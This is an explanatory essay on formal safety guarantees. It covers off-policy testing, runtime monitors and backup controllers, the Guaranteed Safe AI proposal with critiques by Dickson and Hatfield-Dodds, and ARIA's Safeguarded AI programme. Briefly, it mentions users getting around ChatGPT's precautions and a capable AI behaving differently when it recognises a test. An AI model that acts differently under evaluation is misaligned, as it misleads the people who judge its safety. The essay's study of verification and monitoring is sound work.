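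### Using the records of an older policy

Many new policies replace one that already works. Tangri and Calliess test such a policy on the old policy's records before it controls the real machine. They weight each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. If the new policy takes an action 30% of the time and the old one 20%, the weight for that step is 1.5. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new policy's expected cost, and a betting test turns this estimate into an upper limit on that cost. The simulator only supplies candidate policies, so a poor simulator means the method needs more records but does not make it less safe.

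They also divide the permitted error probability among all future tests. The simplest version gives each test a smaller share than the one before, which keeps the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy below a fixed limit. The same division would fix the repeated testing in *SMC-ES*.

The method does not fit the zero-violation standard, though. It limits an expected cost, and no policy could pass with a limit of zero because an upper bound from finite data is always positive. It also needs an old policy that varies its actions at random, since data from a deterministic policy contain no alternative actions. The weights also multiply across steps, so a weight of 1.5 per step gives a product of 58 after ten steps and 4 × 10¹⁷ after a hundred. Tangri and Calliess assume a known maximum weight and cap anything above it, but if real weights exceed the cap, the estimated cost comes out too low.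 In practice, the new policy therefore has to stay close to the old one.

### Noticing that the model no longer fits

A monitor compares each observation with the model while the system runs. For the tank, it calculates x(t+1) − x(t) − u(t) and raises an alarm if the result is outside the range from −1.0 to 1.0. The first push of 1.2 triggers the alarm while the water is at 6.2 or below. Nine more such pushes would raise the level to at most 8.0, so the operators have nine steps to close the inflow.

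Some errors take longer to detect. If the probability of a push rises from 0.10 to 0.11, each push still looks normal, and it takes about 8,000 steps, or most of a year with hourly steps, to clearly distinguish the change from chance. A wrong constraint never triggers the alarm, because the tank still behaves as predicted.

The system also needs a backup controller to switch to when an alarm sounds. The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced controller may do anything that leaves the system in a state from which a simple backup can recover. A verifier only has to check this a couple of steps ahead, but the check relies on the model. Since an alarm means the model is wrong, engineers should prove the backup safe under much rougher conditions than the main controller. A closed valve meets this requirement, but a drone with a broken rotor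 may have no such backup.

### A world model for AI systems in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes giving AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that engineers seek for pumps and aircraft. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. These parts correspond to the environment model, the constraints, and the test or proof in the zero-violation standard.

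Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot support high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. With better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

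People are the hardest part of the environment to model. The paper suggests describing them, like rain in the tank's model, by a set of possible behaviors without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every behavior in the set.

### The objection that nobody can model people

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered programming errors, not whether the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so verifying it leaves the other 80% untouched. Dickson considers the most serious AI threats even harder to model because they involve human bodies and minds. For example, proving that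 a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would require knowing who will eventually read it and in what context.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, argues that a world model shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

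Proponents mainly reply that a model can be vague and still be true. For example, a proof can rely on a temperature staying below 50 degrees without a prediction of its exact value. Dickson holds that predicting a virus's effects precisely would require simulating a human body for years. *In response to critiques* replies that one could instead check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would require far less knowledge.

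The tank example shows the limit of this reply. A larger set of disturbances is more likely to include the disturbances that actually occur, but less likely to permit a safe policy. If the model allows people to do anything, it is certainly correct, but hardly any useful system can meet the safety definition. The vague description therefore has to rule out a good deal of human behavior, which requires the knowledge that the critics say is missing. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how one would construct such a description of human psychology, and the post contains no example.

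Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This does not quite follow, because a harmful plan requires predicting only one course of events, while a guarantee requires a bound on all of them. Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This reply is stronger, but it does not settle whether the proof is worth the effort, which was Hatfield-Dodds's complaint.

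The two sides disagree less about scope than they seem to. *In response to critiques* concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individual people do. It recommends using the approach in well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains, and argues that securing these would limit the damage a hostile person or AI could cause. Dickson is mainly skeptical about threats outside those domains.

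### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of the idea described in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a programme first led by Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before. Because commercial AI had progressed faster than expected, the programme also moved £18 million from training its own models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs.

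ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) invited proposals on 20 May for the first applications, which are in cybersecurity. This is a sensible choice given the critics' arguments, because a program's instructions have exact definitions and a model of them can be nearly complete. It also has a precedent in an earlier US defence programme, where formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, among them a helicopter.

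Energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. In those fields the model has to include weather, wear and people again. Ammann lists run-time monitoring among the safeguards. As of May 2026, the programme had not decided whether to open another call for applications before it ends in late 2027.
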